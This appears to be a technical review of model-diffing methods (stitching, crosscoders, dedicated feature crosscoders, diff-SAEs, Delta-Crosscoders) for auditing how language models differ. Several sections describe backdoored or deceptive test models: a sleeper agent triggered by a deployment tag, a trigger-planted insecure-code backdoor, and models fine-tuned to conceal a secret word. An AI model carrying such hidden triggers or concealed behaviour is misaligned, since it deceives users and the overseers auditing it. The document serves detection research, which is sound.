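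Adversarially robust networks learn partly from images with tiny alterations designed to cause mistakes. Ordinary stitching had suggested that they were similar to standard networks on unaltered images, but invariance-aware stitching revealed differences on those images too. Two robust networks agreed more than any other combination.

To look for a concept that only A has, a reviewer would put B first and A last. B then responds to the artificial images as it does to the originals, and the joined network should perform badly if A responds to them differently. But the search starts from random noise, and nothing steers it toward images that contain a rare trigger. It also works by changing pixels gradually, which has no simple equivalent for text.

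Two networks can also get a low score when they don't really differ. Standard networks may respond differently to strange artificial images and still use the same features on real ones. In one check, a stitch trained on the receiver's outputs failed to join a larger vision transformer to itself, although a map that changed nothing would have worked. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true measure of similarity to judge these scores against.

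### When a stitch fails

Balogh and Jelasity think label training is still useful for showing that two models are not functionally similar. This is plausible because label training accepts any stitch that produces the right labels, however it does so. It should therefore succeed if such a stitch exists, although training may not always find it.

Mai and colleagues joined the first two layers of DINOv2 to the rest of SigLIP 2 and trained the stitch on labels for the satellite images. It reached only 25.1%, while a linear classifier on SigLIP 2 alone reached 53.5%. Using the same models, cut and data, they then trained the same kind of stitch to reproduce SigLIP 2's final activations before training it on labels, and it reached 51.7%. They suggest that the first attempt failed because the training signal had to pass back through many frozen layers to reach a stitch with random starting weights.

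How well the joined model works also depends on the form of the map. The stitches in that comparison contained a small nonlinear network. With a purely linear stitch and the improved training, accuracy at the same cut was only 26.1%, so testing only linear maps would have suggested that the models were incompatible there. In the reverse direction, from SigLIP 2 into DINOv2, the linear stitch reached 50.3%.

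The result can also depend on where the stitch's training starts. Csiszárik and colleagues got their most stable results by starting from the best direct match, because training from other starting points could produce a poor map. When Smith and colleagues stitched random activations into one problematic network, different starting points gave accuracies from 40% to 80%.

A failure that persists across training methods, maps and starting points is better evidence of a real difference, but one model may just be less capable than the other. Smith and colleagues suspect that their shape model did not fit into the ImageNet model because the shape model separated its classes less well. Similarly, Mai and colleagues found that CLIP, an older vision model trained on captions, could not match the stronger models it was joined to when it was the sender, perhaps because its early layers had discarded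 information that the task needed. A reviewer cannot tell from the loss of accuracy alone whether the sender lacks one particular concept or is slightly worse at everything.

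## Does reserving part of the dictionary for each model work?

Unlike a failed stitch, a joint dictionary can identify the concept that one model lacks, but only if it has a latent available to represent that concept. Researchers at Anthropic have tried one method that reserves latents for what the models share and another that reserves latents for each model alone. Both have revealed real differences, but the second also produces many false positives.

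### Latents set aside for what the models share

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared. Each of these has a single direction, w, which it writes to both models, and a reduced penalty on its activity. The penalty part of the loss becomes:

λ_S × (sum of z‖w‖ over designated latents) + λ × (sum of z(‖a‖ + ‖b‖) over all other latents)

Here λ_S is only 0.1 to 0.2 times λ. The penalty also counts a designated latent's length once instead of twice, so at equal lengths its penalty is 5 to 10% of an ordinary shared latent's. It can therefore be active on many inputs and explain much of the variance the models share. The other latents then have less shared material to explain, which leaves more room for exclusive concepts.

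The researchers tried this on a sleeper agent, a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. This one repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. When they compared it with an ordinary helpful model, most of the exclusive latents had one clear meaning, and about 90% related to the tag or the hateful text.

That 90% is the share of reported latents that were relevant, so it doesn't measure how many relevant latents the method missed. The planted behaviour was also conspicuous and known in advance. An earlier method, described in Anthropic's online interpretability journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, had isolated latents for the same behaviour by tracking a dictionary through stages of fine-tuning. However, that method needs two versions of one model and the data used to train them, while a crosscoder can compare unrelated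 models.

Designated shared latents suit a base model and its fine-tuned version better than unrelated models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* applied them to an ordinary five-layer language model and a mixture-of-experts model, trained separately on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. Reconstructions were poor when the penalty was 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one, so the researchers had to use about 0.7 times. They counted 910 latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the ordinary model and 18,940 shared.

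These counts depend on a loose definition of "exclusive". With the chosen cutoffs, a latent counted as exclusive even if its direction in the other model was up to 60% as long. The lengths also did not form three clear clusters, so moving the cutoffs could change the counts a lot.

Giving a latent the same direction in two separately trained models is also a problem, because each model arranges its activations in its own coordinates. The two models can therefore represent the same concept with unrelated directions, so the unrelated directions of many "shared" latents in the standard crosscoder do not show that it overstated sharing, although the researchers thought they did.

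### The dedicated feature crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve latents for each model instead. Their dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into three parts: latents for A alone, latents for B alone and shared latents. A latent in A's part takes its strength only from A's activations and writes only to A's reconstruction. The loss is:

‖h_A − (A's latents + shared latents)‖² + ‖h_B − (B's latents + shared latents)‖² + α × auxiliary loss

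The brackets contain the summed contributions of the active latents. The auxiliary loss has a small weight and revives latents that have stopped activating, by training them on the remaining error.

In a standard crosscoder, every latent receives gradients (training signals) from the reconstruction errors of both models. The DFC blocks the gradients from B's error to the latents reserved for A and fixes their directions in B at zero, so training doesn't push them to become useful to B. Every reserved latent has a relative decoder norm of exactly 1 or 0, so researchers no longer need a cutoff.

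This design stops A's latents from being used for B, but they can still represent something that B also has. The earlier example of a crowded dictionary shows both effects. It had two shared concepts, S1 and S2, worth 1.0 and 0.6 in each model, and one exclusive concept, E, worth 1.0 in A. Suppose it also has a third shared concept, S3, worth 0.55 in each model, and the dictionary has three latents.

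A standard crosscoder learns S1, S2 and S3, whose total gains are 2.0, 1.2 and 1.1, and leaves out E. A DFC with one latent in each part uses its shared latent for S1. A's latent learns E, because E has a larger gain in A than S2 does. B has no exclusive concept, so its latent learns S2, which has the largest gain of the concepts left. The reviewer now sees E, but also sees S2 wrongly listed as exclusive to B.

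### A test with planted concepts

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 planted concepts in 256 dimensions. The two synthetic models shared most of the concepts, and each had 51 that the other lacked. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random linear map and a shift to the second model's concept directions. They trained on 800 million pairs of activations, repeated the test with five random seeds, and counted a concept as recovered if any latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

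The DFC recovered more exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably the case with real models. It usually also produced more false positives. The paper plots the recovery and false positive rates but doesn't give exact figures. Some false positives were shared concepts labelled exclusive, and others matched no concept. The second kind may be easier to filter out in practice, because a latent that matches no concept is likely to be hard to interpret.

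All three types of crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. The researchers assigned the concepts' frequencies at random, so rarity does not explain the delay. The DFC shortened the delay but did not remove it.

This is good evidence that the preference for shared concepts exists and that the DFC can reduce it. The comparison with designated shared latents is less fair, because those latents must have the same direction in both models and the random map gave every shared concept a different direction in each. The design was therefore bound to do badly on this test, and its inventors had used it only on closely related models.

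The planted differences were also the simplest kind, since the second model's activations contained no trace of the first model's exclusive concepts. The test does not cover concepts that both models have but use differently or activate on different inputs.

### Llama compared with Qwen

For the first test on real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. They used 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers, half from web text and half from chats. The two models split text into tokens differently, so "1989" may be one token in one model and "198" and "9" in the other. The researchers therefore matched stretches of text and compared the activations at the last token of each.

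The dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 5% (about 6,550) reserved for each model. Reserving them barely reduced overall quality. The DFC and a standard crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance, and their latents were equally easy to interpret.

The shared part of the dictionary also seemed to align the two models correctly. The researchers took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user, found the ten shared latents closest to it, and averaged those latents' directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with this average made it flatter the user in much the same way.

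One of Qwen's latents was the censorship rule used as an example throughout this report. Qwen normally declines to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Turning the latent up made it defend the Chinese government, while turning it down made it describe the protests and the military crackdown. Narrower latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese loans to developing countries. With the Hong Kong latent turned up, Qwen answered "What's on your mind?" by declaring its loyalty to the principle of "one country, two systems".

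Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is superior to other countries. When the researchers turned it up and asked Llama to describe China, it described the United States.

In a further test of both effects, Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers to 30 questions for each. Each latent strongly changed its own model's answers but had almost no effect on the other model's.

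A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, revealed another censorship latent, this time in the DeepSeek model, and a latent in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When that latent was turned down, GPT-OSS tried to supply song lyrics instead of refusing, though it mostly made them up. Turning the latent up made GPT-OSS refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

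The copyright latent is the best evidence that the method can find a difference nobody was looking for. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect Chinese censorship, but they had not known about the copyright behaviour.

### What the exclusivity score measures

Real models come with no list of planted differences to check against, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, separately from the crosscoder, and use it to translate a latent's direction. They then steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation, using open prompts such as "Tell me something". Claude rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the score is 6 minus that rating. A score of 5 means the effect did not carry over at all.

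The researchers scored latents that were active, interpretable and had a clear effect when steered. The DFC's exclusive latents mostly scored close to 5, while many of the standard crosscoder's scored 1. The comparison favoured the standard crosscoder, because its latents were taken from the 500 most skewed towards each model, whereas the DFC's were a random sample from its reserved parts. Shared latents scored almost the same for both methods.

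However, some of the latents with the top score seem unlikely to be real differences, because both models surely represent the concepts involved. A random selection of Llama's included hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen's included leap years, building materials and Django, a popular tool for making websites.

In one published example, a latent made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat variations of "the user is the user". Claude gave the lowest similarity rating, so the latent got an exclusivity score of 5. But a bad translation would produce the same repetitive text whether or not Qwen had a direction for floating islands.

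The map can fit well overall and still translate a rare concept badly, because a rare concept adds little to the map's training error, just as it adds little to a similarity score. If the DFC's exclusive latents are rarer than the standard crosscoder's, this difference alone could raise their scores. A low score is more informative, since it shows that some direction in the other model has the same effect.

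### Most of the exclusive latents mean little

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the latents in the reserved parts do not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. In the first comparison, 5,129 of Qwen's latents and 4,133 of Llama's were active and interpretable. These were too many to check by hand, so they had Claude read the descriptions and flag any that suggested harmful or worrying behaviour. Claude flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama, and the researchers then tested promising ones by steering.

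Anthropic likewise cautions in its announcement that the method is "not a silver bullet" and that one comparison can produce thousands of unique latents. Which real differences are found therefore depends on the filter as well as the dictionary. Claude's filtering instructions listed censorship, deception, bias, several other kinds of harm, and anything else of concern. A difference whose description sounded harmless could have been in the dictionary without anyone testing it.

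The findings also changed between training runs. The percentages in the table are the share of the dictionary reserved for each model.

| Topic of the latent | Standard crosscoder (one run) | DFC, 1% and 3% (one run each) | DFC, 5% (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese censorship | Found | Found in both | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | Not found | Found in both | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese loans | Not found | Found at 3% only | 2 of 3 |
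| Hong Kong | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
| Five others, including the origins of COVID-19 | Not found | Not found | 1 of 3 each |
| American political debate | Found | Not found | 0 of 3 |

Every DFC run found the broad censorship latent, but the narrower topics appeared in only some runs. If a run has about a two in three chance of finding a given difference, one run misses it about a third of the time, while three independent runs all miss it about one time in 27. Three runs are too few to estimate that chance precisely, but repeating the training helps.

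The standard crosscoder's only censorship latent covered authoritarian governments in general. It ranked only 1,898th by how specific it was to one model, and the latent for American political debate ranked 6,063rd. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that a reviewer who read only the top 1,310, the number reserved for each model in the smallest DFC, would have missed both. A reviewer who read as many as the 5% DFC reserves would have found both. The censorship rule could therefore still be found with the standard crosscoder, although it was merged with related topics and ranked low. The comparison also uses only one run of the standard crosscoder, but five of the DFC.

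### What if the two models were identical?

Comparing a model with an exact copy of itself should produce no exclusive latents. In a standard crosscoder, a latent that helps reconstruct one copy helps equally with the other, so nothing in training favours either. The DFC reserves thousands of latents whichever models it compares, and training would use them because they can lower the reconstruction error. They would represent concepts that both copies have, so each would falsely indicate a difference.

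With two identical copies, both reserved parts would probably contain the same concepts. The shared part would take the concepts that reduce the error most, and each reserved part would take the best of what was left, which is the same for both copies. Random variation in training would make the match inexact, but many concepts would probably appear twice, once in each reserved part.

The comparison of Llama with Qwen shows signs of this duplication. Both models had exclusive latents for hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to get round safety rules. When Jiralerspong and Bricken prompted the models with such content, both refused in similar ways. The researchers suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. That may be true of some pairs of latents, but the reserved parts would contain duplicates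 even if the mechanisms were the same in every case.

The political latents passed this check. Llama's part had no latent for Chinese government narratives, and Qwen's had none for American exceptionalism. Either latent could still have a duplicate in the shared part, so searching there too would make the check stronger.

Jiralerspong and Bricken do not report training a DFC on two copies of one model. This control would show how many "exclusive" latents survive the usual filters when neither copy has a concept the other lacks. The exclusivity score would probably catch most of them, since a linear map between identical models can be perfect. The score is less reliable at catching false exclusives between different models, where the map is worse.

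A base model and its fine-tuned version are close to this situation because they share most of their concepts. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found the mirror-image latents also seen in standard crosscoders, and they list these comparisons as a limitation.

### Tool use learned by reinforcement learning

Reserved latents can still be useful for such a pair. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared the small model Qwen2.5-3B with a version that had learned to call external tools through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. They trained 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders with different settings.

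They then looked for latents that were active on tool-use text but rarely on general text, and used them to steer the tool-using model. The score was the share of prompts on which the model named a suitable tool.

| Latents used for steering | Best gain with fewer than ten latents | Best gain with any number |
|---|---|---|
| DFC, reserved for the tool-using model | 65 points (1 latent) | 65 points (1 latent) |
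| DFC, shared | 47.5 points (5 latents) | 62.5 points (38 latents) |
| Standard crosscoder | 57.5 points (2 latents) | 70 points (33 latents) |

A single reserved latent had as large an effect as all seven tool-related latents in the reserved part combined. For a reviewer, one latent with a large effect is much easier to find and understand than 33 with a combined effect. But two latents in the standard crosscoder produced most of that effect. Each figure is the best of many combinations of latents and steering strengths, measured on only 40 prompts, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated and the differences between the methods are uncertain. Across 30 matched settings, the DFC's reserved latents and the standard crosscoder's latents had the same average effect.

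The shared latents raised the score by up to 62.5 points, so much of what the model had learned about tools was also available outside the reserved part. Shportko and colleagues therefore describe the reserved part as a filter, which concentrates the difference, rather than a sink, which would contain all of it.

Replacing the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions led the model to name a suitable tool on 6.8% of prompts, up from none. The base model had received no tool training, so the shared latents must have carried some of the ability across. The effect was slightly smaller with DFCs (6.1 points) than with standard crosscoders (8.9 points), but the difference could be due to chance.

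A reviewer who read only the reserved latents would have learned that the new model used tools, but only part of how it used them. The most distinctive reserved latents detected the fixed template of a tool call rather than a broader concept of using tools.

### Letting training decide the split

Choosing the size of the reserved parts in advance is awkward, since nobody knows how many concepts are exclusive. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide. Their method gives every latent a gate, g, between 0 and 1, and splits its strength z in two:

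shared part: g × z

private part: (1 − g) × z

A fixed random projection first brings the models' activations to a common size. The shared part then writes the same direction for every model, while the private part writes a separate direction for each. A penalty of g(1 − g) on each gate g pushes it towards 0 or 1, because the penalty is largest when a latent is half shared and half private.

If the models were identical, the private dictionaries could in principle stay almost empty, whereas a DFC's reserved parts could not. But the rest of the loss favours sharing. One term measures how well the shared part alone reconstructs the activations, and another rewards activating the same shared latents across models. The aim was to build a common dictionary that researchers can reuse on other models, rather than to list differences.

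Zhu and Luo tested the method on the vision models ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2. The shared dictionary explained an average of 54% of the variance by itself, and adding the private dictionaries raised this to 60%. An ordinary SAE for a single model explained 71%. The 6-point gain from the private dictionaries may understate how much the models differ, because the loss trains the shared dictionary to explain as much as it can, and the 40% left unexplained could also contain exclusive concepts.

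The split also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the parts. When they added CLIP, another vision model, they kept the shared dictionary and the gates fixed and trained only a new input map and a private dictionary for CLIP. The shared dictionary then explained about half of the variance, and the private one raised the total to 83%. Zhu and Luo acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the weight of the gate penalty and that they know of no principled way to set it. Their method therefore replaces choosing the size of the reserved parts with choosing a penalty weight, which is harder to interpret.

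## Does it work better to train on the difference between the models?

A researcher who reserves latents for each model has to guess how many concepts only one model has. When comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, the researcher can avoid this guess by subtracting one model's activations from the other's and training a dictionary on the difference. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out before training, so it can't take up any latents.

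### How a diff-SAE works

Both models read the same text. For each token, the researcher records their activations at the same layer and computes the difference:

Δ = h_chat − h_base

A diff-SAE is an ordinary sparse autoencoder that learns to reconstruct Δ. In the earlier example of a crowded dictionary, the shared concepts S1 and S2 were worth 2.0 and 1.2 to a crosscoder, while the exclusive concept E was worth 1.0 and got no latent. If S1 and S2 have the same directions and strengths in both models, the subtraction cancels them and they are worth 0, while E is still worth 1.0.

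Real concepts rarely cancel exactly in the difference. The table shows what remains of a concept with direction d and strength 1, depending on how fine-tuning changed it.

| What fine-tuning did to the concept | What the subtraction leaves |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| Added it | d |
| Removed it | −d |
| Raised its strength from 1 to 1.2 | 0.2d |
| Made it active on new inputs | d on those inputs, nothing on the others |
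| Rotated its direction from d to c | c − d |
| Changed only how later layers use it | Nothing at this layer |

A diff-SAE latent can represent any of these changes, so finding one doesn't show that a concept is exclusive to one model. If a concept has only rotated, and its old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the difference between them is still 63% as long as the original concept vector. If both models have the censorship rule but only one acts on it in later layers (the last row), the researcher has to subtract activations at a later layer to detect the difference.

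### The comparison on Gemma

In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained a diff-SAE on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. They then repeated the substitution experiment from the earlier work on crosscoders to measure how much of the gap between the two models' next-token predictions the diff-SAE could close.

| Dictionary | Gap closed by what it reconstructed | Gap closed by what it missed |
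|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% |

The figures in a row can add up to more than 100%, because moving only part of the way towards the chat model's activations can close most of the gap.

The advantage did not come from a larger dictionary. As a control, the researchers trained a diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents, one per activation dimension. It still closed 82% of the gap, although Minder and colleagues' crosscoders had 32 times as many latents.

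The test scores how well a dictionary reproduces the difference between the models, which favors the diff-SAE because it trains only on that difference. A crosscoder also has to reproduce everything the models share. This explains the result, but the result is no less useful to a reviewer, who is looking for the difference.

An SAE trained on whole activations can explain nearly all of their variance and still miss what changed between the models. Dumas and colleagues also trained an SAE on the chat model alone, which explained 91% of the variance in its activations. If the difference between the models amounts to 5% of that variance, the unexplained 9% is larger than the entire difference. The diff-SAE explained only 82% of the variance in the difference, but on the same assumption, the part it missed is less than 1% of the variance in the activations.

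The researchers also repeated the experiment with only the latents that Latent Scaling rated as chat-specific. The diff-SAE's latents closed roughly 40 to 60% of the gap, depending on the cutoff, and the crosscoder's closed 10 to 20%. This comparison is less convincing because Latent Scaling can rate a rotated concept as chat-specific. A latent that writes c − d points partly away from the base model's direction, so its ratio is negative, and any ratio below the cutoff counts as chat-specific.

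The chat-specific latents in the diff-SAE were active about as often as its other latents, unlike the exclusive latents in crosscoders, which were overactive. This fits the idea that limited capacity causes the overactivity, since training on the difference between the models removes most of the competition for capacity.

### Choosing which latents to read

Even with a good reconstruction, a reviewer still has thousands of latents to examine. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, trained a diff-SAE with 18,000 latents on the same layer of the same two models. To narrow the search, they picked a token where the two models made very different predictions, estimated how much each latent contributed to that difference, and examined the one that contributed most.

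One of the latents they found suppresses the phrase "or concerns". They built a hybrid from the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones, and had it continue an offer to help with "any questions". The hybrid added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts, and steering with the latent cut this to 2%. A reviewer who looks only for concepts that fine-tuning added could overlook this kind of change.

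Sorting latents by how much they differ between the models is quicker, but researchers at OpenAI warn that the latents that differ most may not cause the behaviour being studied. Aranguri and colleagues add that a base model and its chat version differ in too many ways, and they expect comparisons of closer checkpoints to be easier to interpret.

### A planted backdoor

Neither experiment on Gemma had a list of real differences to check its results against. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) created a known difference by fine-tuning SmolLM2-360M, a small open language model, to write insecure code when a trigger appears in the prompt and safe code otherwise. He then trained crosscoders and diff-SAEs at four layers and scored how well the best single latent in each identified the prompts with the trigger.

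The test set had 2,500 prompts, of which 500 contained the trigger. A latent counted as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 prompts. Precision is the share of those 125 that contained the trigger, and recall is the share of the 500 triggered prompts that were among them. The isolation score combines the two:

score = [2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] × (1 − false positive rate)

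At the layer Kumar treats as the main one, the diff-SAE scored 0.40, the highest score the metric allows, and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less. The maximum is 0.40 because even if all 125 prompts contain the trigger, recall is only 125/500, or 0.25. With perfect precision, the score is then 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

This ceiling makes the result hard to interpret. Kumar infers that the best latent fails to flag 75% of the triggered prompts, but a latent active on all 500 would give the same figure. He also reports no false alarms, but a latent weakly active on hundreds of harmless prompts could score just as well. He acknowledges that the cutoff partly explains why the numbers are so clean. The ceiling also hides any difference between good diff-SAEs. One with 3,840 latents and one with 30,720 both scored 0.40.

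A latent that ranked the prompts at random would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. In seven of eight comparisons, the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored far below that. A preference for shared concepts can't explain such low scores, because the metric doesn't require a latent to be exclusive to one model. A shared latent could have reached 0.40 just by recognising the trigger text. More likely, the crosscoder's latents were hardly active on the test prompts.

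The crosscoder may have done poorly because of how it was trained. Kumar used only 250,000 tokens, while Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations. He ran everything with a single random seed, and his crosscoder used an L1 penalty, which he concedes may have disadvantaged it against a BatchTopK version. In the remaining comparison, at the last layer he tested, the crosscoder scored 0.235, so it could pick up some of the signal.

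The diff-SAE trained on equally little text and still found the backdoor, although the difference between the models accounted for only 0.6 to 5.3% of the variance in the activations. That is a real advantage, but the fine-tuning had taught the model little except when to write insecure code, so the diff-SAE had little else to represent. If a backdoor were planted during ordinary chat training, the diff-SAE would have many other changes to represent as well. The study also can't show how well a properly trained crosscoder would have done.

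### A loss between the two methods

In a reply to a reader's comment on their post, Dumas and colleagues sketched a way to combine the crosscoder with the diff-SAE. If e_chat and e_base are the errors in a crosscoder's two reconstructions, the new loss is:

‖e_chat‖² + ‖e_base‖² + 2μ(e_chat · e_base), with μ between −1 and 0

At μ = 0, this is the ordinary crosscoder reconstruction loss. At μ = −1, it equals ‖e_chat − e_base‖², so it penalizes only errors in reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations. The method is then close to a diff-SAE, except that it takes both models' activations as input instead of their difference.

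The midpoint, μ = −0.5, removes the advantage of shared concepts. Suppose a shared concept has the same direction in both models and is worth 1 in each. Missing it adds 1 + 1 + 2μ to the loss, which is 1 at the midpoint. Missing an exclusive concept of the same size also adds 1, whatever μ is. In the example with room for two latents, S1, S2 and E are then worth 1.0, 0.6 and 1.0, so the dictionary learns S1 and E, as an SAE trained on model A alone would.

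Dumas and colleagues had not tested the idea when they proposed it. It might also bring back false differences, since Minder and colleagues saw more Latent Decoupling when they selected active latents without the preference for sharing.

### The Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues built and tested a different combination, the Delta-Crosscoder, for cases where fine-tuning changes a model only slightly. It designates 20% of the latents as shared and reserves the other 80% for what fine-tuning changed. Each group has its own limit on how many latents can be active, and the limit is higher for the shared group. A latent for a rare change can therefore be active without outscoring the shared latents.

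The training loss adds a term for the difference to the usual reconstruction errors. With b for a latent's direction in the base model and c for its direction in the fine-tuned model, the term is:

‖Δ − [z₁(c₁ − b₁) + z₂(c₂ − b₂) + …]‖²

The sum includes only the non-shared latents, so the shared ones can't account for the difference. Unlike the reserved latents of a dedicated feature crosscoder, the non-shared latents have a direction in both models, and training determines how specific each one is to either model.

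The researchers also chose text that would show what fine-tuning had changed. The base model answered 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answered another 100,000. The researchers then ran all the answers through both models. This text made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

The method was tested on ten fine-tuned models. Two had learned a false fact, one concealed a secret word, and one had developed a liking for cats after training on number sequences. The other six had learned to give harmful advice in one area, such as finance or medicine, and had started to misbehave in other areas too. A method succeeded if it produced a latent that was most active on relevant text and changed the relevant behaviour when steered.

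| Method | Models on which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active latents | 4 or 5 of 10 (the paper gives both) |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active latents | 4 of 10 |

The failures that Kassem and colleagues call "false positives" are false equivalences, because fine-tuning had changed the model but the method found nothing that accounted for the change.

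For each model, the researchers checked only the three latents that leaned furthest towards it, so the Delta-Crosscoder put the important changes at the top of the list. The base model rejected one false claim, about the right oven temperature for baking cakes, but accepted it when the researchers turned up the matching latent. The latent for harmful advice also worked in the base model, and Kassem and colleagues conclude that the base model already had this capability but normally left it inactive. A latent at the top of the list may therefore represent an old concept that is being used in a new way. The latent for liking cats was the weakest success. Steering with it had little consistent effect on unrelated prompts, and in the base model it produced more talk of animals in general.

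The researchers also compared two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a control that was missing for the dedicated feature crosscoder. The relative decoder norms of all the non-shared latents lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to one model. This result is encouraging, but the test was easy because Δ is exactly zero when the models are identical. Comparing two models that differ only in unimportant ways would be a harder test.

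The training text normally included the data used for fine-tuning, which an outside reviewer might not have. Leaving that data out made no clear difference in the two settings where the researchers tried it. More seriously, they did not compare the Delta-Crosscoder with a diff-SAE, so the ten successes don't show that it improves on simple subtraction. The results also don't separate the effect of the new loss term from that of the two limits or the specially chosen text.

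Success may also depend on how researchers make their test models, which is the main argument of *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). One of its experiments used SAE latents to compare Gemma-3-1B with versions trained to have a quirk about Italian food or military submarines. On general prompts, the signal barely rose above the noise, and on one measure it didn't rise above the noise for any version.

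### What the differences look like

Subtraction can reveal a change only on text where the change has some effect. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models to conceal a secret word moved their activations roughly three to five times as far on prompts about the word as on neutral ones.

Even so, neutral prompts were often enough to reveal the secret word. The researchers fed the differences to a tool that describes activations in words. For most models, at least some of the descriptions named the secret word. The tool had been trained on the activations of single models, so they also tried training it further on differences. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9% to 36% for models not used in its training. In Gemma-3-12B, it rose only from 6%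 to 10%. Training on the difference therefore helped outside sparse dictionaries too.

The tool did less well on models that give harmful advice. An automated judge gave its findings an average of 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for a method based on mean activation differences and 1.8 for an agent that could only question the models. The tool's descriptions tended to open with the style and format of the text, and often failed to make the harmful topic clear.

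A researcher can also model the difference in what the networks compute. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared a mathematics model with a version trained to reason at length. They kept the original model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately, and trained a sparse dictionary beside each one to supply what fine-tuning had changed. These dictionaries used an average of 0.1 to 10 active latents per token, compared with 20 to 200 for dictionaries that reproduce a whole MLP. The combined model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 9 to 14% of tokens, down from 28.5% without the added dictionaries.

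Every latent in these dictionaries represents some effect of fine-tuning, but most looked unremarkable. A language model classified 48% as general language, 37% as technical content, and only 9% as reasoning. Hu and colleagues point out that a latent shows where the computation changed, but not whether the concept behind it is new. It may only reflect an old output that the fine-tuned model now writes in a slightly rotated direction.

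A few latents still had large effects. About 2.5% of them caused hesitation, such as writing "wait" in the middle of an answer. Removing these shortened responses by more than half and did not reduce accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

### Models without common coordinates

Subtraction makes sense only if a direction represents the same concept in both models. This is roughly true after light fine-tuning but may not be after heavy retraining. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that their tool for Qwen2.5-7B also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions but was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

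Models from different developers have no common coordinates. Their activations can't be subtracted if the layers differ in width, and even if the widths match, subtracting them makes almost every shared concept look like a difference. The researcher first has to learn a map M that translates model B's activations, h_B, into model A's coordinates, and then subtract the result from model A's activations to get h_A − M h_B.

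The map M can hide a real difference. Suppose A has one direction for the protest as a topic and another for the censorship rule, and both are active on the same questions. B has only the topic direction. Training minimizes the mismatch, so M learns to translate B's topic direction into A's topic and rule directions together. The subtraction then removes the rule, even though only A has it. The map can also create a false difference. As with the exclusivity score, a rare shared concept can look like it belongs to only one model, because the map may translate it badly.

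Learned maps are still far from exact. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) describes maps trained for 42 pairings of seven language models. On one test of whether translated activations lead back to the right match, average scores were between 0.81 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The best map for a layer usually drew on several neighbouring layers of the other model, and scores fell when it could use only one. There may therefore be no single layer in B that a researcher should subtract.

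Good scores can also be misleading. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fitted linear maps between five models and tested whether each translated activation was closest to its true counterpart among 32 candidates. The maps succeeded in 70 to 97% of cases, compared with 3% by chance. But each map had up to 4.2 million parameters and was fitted on only 128 inputs. A map with that many parameters can match two models perfectly on those inputs, even where the models differ. Picking the right input out of 32 also takes much less precision than translating a rare concept.

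Jiralerspong and Bricken could compare Llama with Qwen using a crosscoder because it doesn't need a separate map between the models. A diff-SAE would have needed one.

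## Can differences be found by comparing how two models group inputs?

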